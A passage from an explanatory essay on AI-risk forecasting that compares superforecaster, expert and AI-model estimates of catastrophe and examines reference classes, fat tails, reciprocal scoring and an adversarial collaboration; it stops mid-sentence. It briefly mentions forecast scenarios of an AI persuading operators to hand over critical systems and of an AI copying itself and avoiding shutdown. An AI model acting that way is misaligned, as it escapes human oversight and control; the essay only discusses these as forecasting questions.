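The XPT superforecasters gave their estimates in 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than most of them expected. Some of the difference between their 2.13% and the models' 12.3% may come from four years of news, and superforecasters might well give a higher figure today. The LEAP experts' medians are lower than those of the XPT's AI experts, but the two groups are different people, so this is not good evidence that experts have become less worried.

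The AIRO forecasts also come from different models than the ones with proven scores. The institute chose its models for their results on an index of general AI capability, while Cassi's system is a specialised forecaster that combines several models. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The AIRO models were therefore probably a little less accurate than superforecasters at the time. A defender of the lower estimate could attribute the disagreement to this shortfall, though it would be odd for a small difference in accuracy on ordinary questions to produce a sixfold difference in estimates of catastrophe, unless accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to such estimates.

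All these figures are for catastrophe, not extinction, which is much less likely. Dividing the XPT's median extinction forecasts by its median catastrophe forecasts suggests that 18% to 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. If the same shares applied to the 2026 forecasts, the models' 12.3% would imply a 2.2% to 3.1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the LEAP experts' 5% would imply 0.9% to 1.3%. Neither group gave these extinction estimates, and the models' forecasts might be based on quite different catastrophe scenarios.

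With these reservations, the comparison shows that forecasters with similar scores on ordinary questions can give very different estimates of AI risk. If the evidence had stayed the same since 2022, the superforecasters' 2.13% and the models' 12.3% could not both be within a factor of two of the true risk, so at least one would be off by more than that despite the forecasters' good scores. The comparison does not show which one. The models may have copied an exaggerated figure from the experts, or the superforecasters may have underestimated a danger that the models assess correctly.

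### How beliefs about AI progress change the estimate

Two forecasters can agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give different estimates of catastrophe, because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The mid-2026 LEAP survey allows a rough calculation of how much this matters. Besides asking for an overall probability, the institute asked the experts to assume particular scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

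| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel reasoned that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

Suppose that only these two scenarios are possible, and that a forecaster gives the rapid one a probability of w. The forecaster's overall estimate for 2100 is then

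(1 − w) × 2% + w × 10%.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI progresses quickly and 2% if it progresses slowly. Raising the probability of fast progress from 20% to 60% raises the overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%, even though the forecaster's view of the danger in each scenario hasn't changed. A group that expected AI to progress too slowly, as superforecasters did after 2022, would therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophe even if it judged the danger in each scenario perfectly.

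The real survey also had a third scenario, moderate progress, which the average expert in 2025 leaned towards. *Introducing LEAP* gives that expert's figures for 2030 as 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. These are the shares of panellists the expert expected to say in 2030 that each scenario had come closest to the truth, so they are not plain probabilities. The calculation also combines medians that may come from different experts, so possibly nobody on the panel holds the combination of views in the example.

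The AIRO models' estimates also depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose, by a median factor of 1.42. That would raise the overall figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This result deserves less confidence than the main forecasts because the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems still lagged behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

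Expecting faster progress cannot fully explain the models' higher estimates, however. With the LEAP experts' figures, even someone certain of rapid progress would put the risk at only 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, while the models gave 6% and 12.3%. Unless the models' forecasts assume even faster progress than the rapid scenario, they must also put the risk at a given speed of progress higher than the median expert does. The panel was divided about that risk. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted that the warnings would come in time.

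## Unprecedented events and errors in the reasoning behind small numbers

Superforecasters, AI experts and language models have estimated the probability of human extinction from AI, an event with no precedent. Some critics think nobody has a sound basis for such an estimate, however good their scores on other questions. Others accept that such estimates can be made but distrust very small ones, because a figure like 0.38% leaves little room for error in the reasoning behind it. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and several co-authors argue that scores on yes-or-no questions are a poor guide to disasters.

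### No past cases to count

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases like the one in question. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of crashing from how often similar drivers in the same city have crashed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction from AI has no such class, and that nothing else can take its place.

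Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past cases can guide a forecast. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's chance of landing heads. Car insurers might get answers that differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is good enough for their business. Political events are harder to compare with past cases. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, forecasters could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, as Tetlock pointed out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons can work in politics, but they consider AI extinction far harder to forecast this way because no past case involved building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one.

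A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one arrives. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an estimate of how much computation a machine would need to match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could stay in control of the machine.

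Forecasters then have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the explanations that XPT participants gave and found speculation instead of models. Participants speculated, for example, that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand them over, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The estimates were correspondingly scattered. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, while the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters differed by a factor of eight. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster.

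Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a track record can make up for this. Suppose someone who is very good at predicting elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe it, because skill with elections has no bearing on aliens.

The example works partly because the claim is startling. If the same person had said that aliens would almost certainly not land, most people would have agreed, but only because they already thought so. Similarly, a reader who already finds extinction far-fetched may accept the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for that reason, yet believe that their track record was what convinced him.

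### Base rates from 0.008% to 36%

People have proposed reference classes all the same. Narayanan and Kapoor mention animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Participants in *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* suggested typical new technologies, the animals that technology has replaced, and the other human species that Homo sapiens outlasted. Rough calculations show how much depends on the choice:

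| Reference class | Past cases | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | 0.008% in 78 years |
| New technologies of any kind | None of 1,000 ended humanity | 0.1% |
| Technologies that transformed whole societies | None of 10 ended humanity | 8% |
| Sudden leaps in a technology | 1 in about 35 | 3%, for a leap and not an extinction |
| Close relatives of Homo sapiens | 4 of 11 died out | 36%, if AI becomes more capable than people |

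The two rows on technologies use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts by treating every possible extinction rate as equally likely. If none of n past cases ended in extinction, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one will. The estimate therefore depends on how many technologies are on the list, with 261 giving the superforecasters' 0.38% and 31 giving the experts' 3%. The absence of any extinction is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be around to make the list if one of the technologies had killed everyone.

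The figure of one in 35 comes from a debate participant who recalled that the research group AI Impacts had checked about 35 technologies for breaks that extrapolation would have missed and found only one, the arrival of nuclear weapons. The other participant replied that Homo sapiens was itself a break from the trend among primates.

The last row combines Neanderthals, Denisovans and two island species from Indonesia and the Philippines, all of which vanished, with the seven other great ape species, which survive. Leaving out the apes would raise the rate from 36% to 100%. It is also unclear how far Homo sapiens caused the disappearances, which took thousands of years.

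The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Superforecasters have a lot of practice at choosing and combining reference classes. But on a typical political question, the possible classes are likely to give much closer rates, and forecasters soon learn from the outcome who chose well, whereas no outcome will correct a bad choice about extinction. This seriously weakens the premise that superforecasters' habits work as well for AI as for politics.

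The experts' 3% has the same problem. The journalist Amanda Shendruk raised this objection to high estimates in particular after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that combining many hunches only produces another hunch. If she is right, readers have no more reason to believe 3% than 0.38%.

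Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless say that anyone who must use one of the numbers should use the superforecasters', and that even this may be far too high. They prefer it because they think domain experts forecast worse than trained forecasters, but the two groups scored about equally on the XPT's short-run questions. They think it may be too high because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and may share its worries about AI. This overlap probably had little effect on the XPT's superforecasters, few of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup.

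They also decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. This may be a fair rule for governments, but it does not help anyone decide which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Using a number that has no firm basis

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification better than a guess. Cotra (2026), who is much more worried about AI, replies with some sympathy for this view in *Science and speculation*. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours and impressions even when they would help a careful person reach the truth. Such rules make science slow but allow people with different starting beliefs to agree. She expects relaxing them would sooner lead to bans on vaccines than to sensible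 rules for AI.

She disagrees about how harmful waiting could be. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. There may not be that much time with AI. In early 2025, the evaluator METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI.

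Arrhenius is a favourable example, because he turned out to be right and many other speculative warnings did not. Cotra also does not offer a reference class or defend a particular probability. But her comparison with courts shows that what a government may act on is a different question from what a careful person should believe, just as a detective can reasonably follow up a rumour that a judge would exclude. The track-record argument is about what to believe.

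Sometimes people also have to decide before better numbers exist. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and delaying and launching were both choices. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how it can conclude that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The essay rejects probabilities for extinction but still relies on a judgement about what makes extinction more likely.

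Even under a looser standard for belief, 0.38% is not a measurement, but people easily mistake it for one. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just “a report of subjective uncertainty”*, observes that the public usually hears probabilities from experts who have a well-understood procedure, such as weather forecasters. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed.

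The economist Tim Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is useful. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he asks what a sensible estimate would look like, since Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, setting a deadline and waiting, does not work for human extinction. He also describes planners at a computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether it would come from mainframes or laptops. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still useless to a company that sold mainframes. Similarly, 0.38% could be correct without helping anyone see how a disaster would begin.

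Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, because people can observe them and they may hold clues about larger ones. Small asteroid impacts help to predict big ones in a similar way, but the laws of gravity are the same for both, while AI changes every year. titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, and that this estimate would describe present systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

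### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A forecaster with a good reference class can still make a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very small probabilities. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the reasoning being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The two terms cover the cases where the argument is sound and where it is flawed. A technical report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

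Serious flaws are more common than one in a thousand in many kinds of work. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff gave the wrong drug dose about 1% to 2% of the time. Errors also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, an American nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers had left out the reactions of one ingredient. A collider in New York ran for five years on a safety argument that overlooked that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. When two researchers corrected the argument, they found an even lower risk, so flawed reasoning does not always make a conclusion too optimistic.

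For AI, suppose that a forecaster's reasoning implies a 0.1% risk of extinction. It has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk is 10% if it is flawed. The overall risk is

0.1% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05 = 0.595%,

or about six times the original figure. The possibility of a flaw adds half a percentage point, an error that would be too small to notice on ordinary tournament questions.

The next table keeps the 5% chance of a flaw and varies the other numbers:

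| Risk if the reasoning is sound | Overall, if a flaw means 1% | Overall, if a flaw means 10% | Overall, if a flaw means 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.38% | 0.41% | 0.86% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.4% |

In the middle column, the superforecasters' figure more than doubles while the experts' figure rises by only about a tenth, so the gap between the groups shrinks from eightfold to fourfold. Very small estimates are less robust than larger ones, whoever makes them.

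A possible flaw in the reasoning has a modest effect on the superforecasters' estimate compared with its effect on physicists' estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Any realistic chance of an error in the theory is far larger than that. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is large enough that both it and the possibility of a flaw can matter.

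Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw in the reasoning could just as well mean the true risk is lower. They reply that practically any other value would be higher than an estimate of one in a billion. This reply is less convincing for an estimate of 0.38%, because the true risk could be much lower. For example, a forecaster might have failed to see how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people. But allowing for a 5% chance of a flaw can lower the overall figure only to 0.36%, while it could raise it above 5%. If flaws lead to underestimates as often as overestimates, allowing for them will usually raise the estimate.

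### Whether forecasters have already allowed for error

A superforecaster's estimate, however, draws on more than one argument, and good forecasters try to allow for what they may have missed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says that an overall probability should include this uncertainty. If the 0.38% estimate already includes it, using that figure as P(X|A) in the formula counts the same uncertainty twice.

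The 0.38% figure alone does not show whether the forecasters allowed for flaws in their reasoning. The debate participant who opposed deferring to superforecasters regarded very low probabilities as conditional on sound reasoning and on not having "massively missed some factor". If 0.38% is the overall risk, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw cannot exceed 0.38%. For example, if a flaw would mean a 10% risk, the chance of a flaw can be at most 3.8%, and if the chance of a flaw is 20%, the risk in that case can be at most 1.9%.

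Limiting the chance of a flaw in their reasoning to 3.8% looks too confident for superforecasters who gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It is easier to defend a 20% chance of a flaw with a low risk of extinction if there is one. Assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median only to 1%, so a mistake about timing would probably not undermine their estimate completely. A mistake about how dangerous such systems would be could undermine it much more, and the 1% figure does not account for that.

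Independent arguments can reduce the problem. Physicists defended the safety of CERN's collider by arguing that any black holes would quickly decay, and that even stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is unlikely can also give several reasons: advanced AI may not arrive this century, people may keep control of it, and it may leave remote survivors alone. If each reason independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand.

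These reasons are probably not independent. If AI turns out to be much more capable than a forecaster expected, it is likely to arrive sooner, be harder to control and be better at finding survivors. Taking the median of many forecasts would not remove a shared mistake like this.

One weakness of the formula is that the risk given a flaw is also a guess. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part to estimate and concede that people have very little idea what it should be for colliders. They also point out that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument. In the first row of the table, changing only this guess raises the overall risk from 0.15% to 2.6%. People who fear AI will choose a higher value than sceptics will, so the calculation cannot settle their disagreement. It is a good reason not to treat 0.38% as exact, but not a good reason to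 replace it with 3%.

### Fat tails and the size of a disaster

Taleb's objection starts from the severity of disasters rather than their probability. If a quantity has thin tails, extreme cases hardly affect the total. For example, the tallest person in a stadium barely changes the crowd's average height. If a quantity has fat tails, a few extreme cases can outweigh all the rest. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examined 2,500 years of pandemics and found that their death tolls are extremely fat-tailed.

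In a simple model of a fat tail, the probability that a loss exceeds some large amount x is (L/x)^α, where L sets the scale and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the average loss among those that exceed a threshold K is

K × α/(α − 1).

If death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the average toll among events above a threshold is 1.5 times the threshold when α = 3 and more than seven times the threshold when α = 1.16. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people. Multiplying that chance by the average toll of such an epidemic gives 15,000 expected deaths when α = 3 and about 72,500 when α = 1.16. The forecaster gets the same Brier score in both cases.

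The probability of large losses and the expected harm from them can even move in opposite directions. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows this with a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. If its spread parameter doubles from 1 to 2 while the average loss stays the same, the chance of an above-average loss falls from 31% to 16%, but the share of the average that comes from those losses rises from 69% to 84%.

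For this reason, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo call superforecasting a "masquerade" in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). They argue that Brier scores suit yes-or-no outcomes, but that an insurer or a government has to prepare for losses of every size. They want risk managers to study the shape of the tail and, where a disaster could spread through a whole system, to demand evidence that something is safe before allowing it.

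Tetlock and colleagues answered that their programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, not to describe the whole range of possible losses. They also argued that precautions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Taleb and his co-authors admit that some warnings are frivolous, but to dismiss a warning, someone has to judge it unlikely. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to CERN's collider.

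Taleb and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They reserve their strictest precautions for processes in which harm multiplies, as when one infected person infects several others. Car accidents do not spread this way. The rule sensibly separates epidemics from traffic, but it does not settle whether a failure of AI would spread like an epidemic. That requires judging what is likely. Tetlock and colleagues are right that such probability judgements are hard to avoid, but this does not mean that superforecasters are good at making them for very rare disasters, and Tetlock and colleagues did not claim that they are.

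Tetlock and colleagues then challenged their critics to be equally open about the track record of their own strategies for profiting from market crashes. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) called it unscientific to draw a general conclusion from one track record, and noted that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in the 2008 crash. The comparison is loose because traders can earn steady profits by taking on a rare risk, whereas forecasters only state a probability. But in both cases, a good record can hide exposure to rare disasters.

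### How far the dispute applies to extinction

The gap between probability and expected harm that Taleb describes nearly disappears for extinction. In his formulas, there is no gap if every event past the threshold does the same harm. The harm from extinction is almost the same throughout that range, because the difference between the XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors and none is less than a millionth of the world's population. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths therefore gives almost exactly the expected loss, and the fatness of the tail makes no difference. People who also count lost future generations will put the harm higher, but it still does not depend on how far below 5,000 the population falls.

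The objection is stronger against the XPT's catastrophe forecasts, because a catastrophe could kill anywhere from 800 million people to everyone. Subtracting the superforecasters' median for extinction from their median for catastrophe leaves a probability of about 1.75% for catastrophes that stop short of extinction. The expected number of deaths from all AI catastrophes, including extinction, is about 44 million if those kill only slightly more than 800 million people and about 170 million if they kill nearly everyone, and the two medians aren't enough to tell which is closer.

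In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013), writing together from the two sides of this debate, said that yes-or-no forecasts are "largely immune" to model errors and to rare, extreme surprises. This is true of absolute error, because a probability can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, while an estimate of a loss can be wrong by any amount. But it doesn't hold for the relative error of very small probabilities. Adding half a percentage point to 0.38% more than doubles it, and so more than doubles the expected deaths calculated by multiplying that probability by eight billion lives.

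Taleb's preferred alternative, extreme value theory, estimates the risk of the largest events from the pattern of other large ones. It would be hard to apply to AI, because there is no record of AI disasters comparable to the 2,500 years of epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb used. Even for epidemics, Taleb and colleagues warn that the past understates the present danger, because modern travel lets a disease reach the whole world.

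## Substitutes for a score when the outcome cannot be observed in time

Forecasters have no past AI disasters to learn from, and nobody can wait until 2100 to find out which group was right. Forecasting researchers have therefore graded people on how well they predict one another's forecasts, brought opponents together to find out why they disagree, and searched for early events that would change either side's estimate.

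### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers instead of the event itself. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot talk to each other. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The organiser pays forecasters more when the squared difference between their answer and the other team's median is smaller. Forecasters can learn their results within days, although the question stays open for a hundred years.

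The method is meant to make honest forecasting the best way to win, because forecasters who expect the other team to look for the truth can do no better than look for it themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people who cannot communicate settle on because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on an answer that took little or no work. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same figure for pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after building a serious model. In each case, anyone who switched alone would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if the forecasters know that at least one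 of them always works hard and all believe that hard work leads everyone to the same figure.

That last condition does not hold for extinction from AI. XPT participants studied the subject for months, and the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of eight. A forecaster then has to guess which conclusion the others will reach, and may score better by reporting that guess than by reporting an honest estimate.

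The model in the paper can show how strong this temptation is. Leaving out the cost of effort, a forecaster's payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)²

where f is the forecast, θ is the truth, m is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is

f = (α × estimate of θ + π × estimate of m) / (α + π).

Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is centred on the truth. A forecaster's own estimate is then the same as the estimate they expect from others, so they report what they believe. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 3% and expects the others to say 0.38%. If the prize matters nine times as much to them as being right, their best answer is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.38%, or about 0.64%.

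Karger and colleagues recognise this danger. They answer that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so betting that they are biased is a poor strategy. This is reasonable for ordinary questions, but for extinction from AI it assumes that their calibration carries over, which is what the track-record argument has to show.

The XPT's headline figures largely avoid this problem, because participants earned nothing for them and so had no financial reason to move them toward the group's view. But for the same reason, the forecasters behind the 0.38% figure lacked the incentive that reciprocal scoring is supposed to provide.

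### Tests on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy under the Brier score, another could win prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy.

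Participants who tried to match the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as those who tried to predict the outcome itself (Brier scoring). Their median scores were −0.52 and −0.53, compared with −0.34 in the control group. Scores are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse on a measure that graded the whole range of outcomes participants thought possible, at −0.51 compared with −0.61.

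The test suited the method of scoring people on how well they predict a panel's forecasts, because the 17 superforecasters on the panel were more accurate than any of the groups, with a median score of −0.87. Anyone who correctly predicted the panel's forecasts would therefore have been close to the truth. Nobody knows whether this would hold for forecasts of extinction from AI.

A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save that year. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people died in the first nine months.

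Most of these forecasters seem to have answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, but by only 15% on average. Their forecasts of total deaths were therefore probably too low because they shared a mistaken view of the pandemic, and reciprocal scoring cannot penalise a mistake that both teams make.

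Tetlock and his two co-authors call measures like this a "silver standard", below the gold standard of scoring forecasts against events. They advise treating these measures warily and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict observable outcomes.

### Why good predictors of others gave lower estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Clancy counts this in favour of the superforecasters, inferring that people who understand others well have better judgement in general, so their own estimates deserve more trust.

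But someone can score well at this task without understanding anyone. Suppose two participants simply assume that both groups think as they do. One believes the risk of extinction from AI is 0.01% and the other believes it is 25%. Their errors are:

| Guess for both groups | Error for superforecasters (0.38%) | Error for AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.37 points, or a factor of 38 | 2.99 points, or a factor of 300 |
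| 25% | 24.6 points, or a factor of 66 | 22 points, or a factor of 8 |

The participant with the low estimate looks far more perceptive when measured in percentage points, but the other participant does better overall when measured by ratios. Because both medians are close to zero, any measure based on percentage points favours people with low estimates who project their own views onto others. This could have produced at least some of the XPT's pattern.

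There is some evidence that participants projected their own views onto others. In the journal version of the XPT results, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. They suggest that these participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because forecasts about 2100 would not be scored in time to embarrass them. The same participants did not make especially extreme short-range forecasts.

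This is a reason to distrust the highest estimates, because someone who wrongly thinks that most informed people share their alarm may have taken that supposed agreement as evidence that the alarm was justified. It is weaker evidence against 3%, because half of the AI experts gave that figure or less, and few of them can have been among the most alarmed.

Predicting a group's answers accurately also does not show that the group is right. A participant who predicted both groups in the XPT perfectly would have answered 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts, and won the prize on both questions without any view about which was closer to the truth. Accuracy about real events would be better evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute later found almost no correlation between that accuracy and risk estimates.

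### Whether better debate would have closed the gap

Some people blamed the quality of the XPT's debate for the lack of agreement. One participant, Damien Laird, wrote that engagement within teams seemed to fall off as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted being unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, having mostly forgotten that some smart people thought otherwise. Alexander, who had read the results, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and had too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

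If these complaints explain the disagreement, a better debate should reduce it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants were worried about AI, and most came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement.

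The project lasted eight weeks. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31, less than the 50 to 100 hours that Karger later mentioned to Rodriguez and Harris.

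Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

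The debate did little to cause even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The two sides seemed to understand each other. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments for both positions, and each side described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. For example, both said that the sceptics' case rested on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how many things would have to go wrong. Three worried participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the worried group. Still, the discussions were much better than those in the XPT and produced hardly more agreement, so poor debate is unlikely to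 explain most of the gap.

The study is less informative about how much a typical XPT participant might have moved, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly and who may be unusually hard to persuade. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked 29 scholars whether their own project had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample is small, and the figures may be too favourable because all the scholars had finished their projects. They could also run experiments to test their theories, which nobody can do for extinction.

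### Why short-run questions would settle so little

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. From about 250 ideas, the researchers selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and developed a few into questions that people studied for about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the long-run risk if it happened.

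The best question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

A small expected change is unavoidable for someone whose estimate is already very low. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to finding evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics would still respond to such evidence, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if an evaluator made that finding.

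Progress on its own would have changed the sceptics' estimates much less. They gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve new mathematical problems of the kind the study specified. Their median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it did not. If they kept to these answers, breakthroughs like those of 2026 would hardly have changed their minds. The worried participants would have become slightly less worried, with a median of 20% instead of about 24%.

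Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, these were superforecasters, and for the worried participants, respected researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the most likely reason is that participants would assume their peers had learned something new. This assumption is sensible, but it suggests that forecasters partly rely on one another, which would make agreement among many superforecasters weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judgements.

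### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two sides were closer on some large questions than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried participants gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%.

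Besides extinction, these very bad outcomes included cases where misaligned AI halved the human population or where AI left people reporting very low wellbeing. Both the wider definition and the longer period therefore contribute to the agreement, but the medians do not show how much each contributes.

A rough calculation shows how far the sceptics' near-term estimate differs from their long-term one. If their 30% were spread at a constant rate over a thousand years, the chance by 2100 would be

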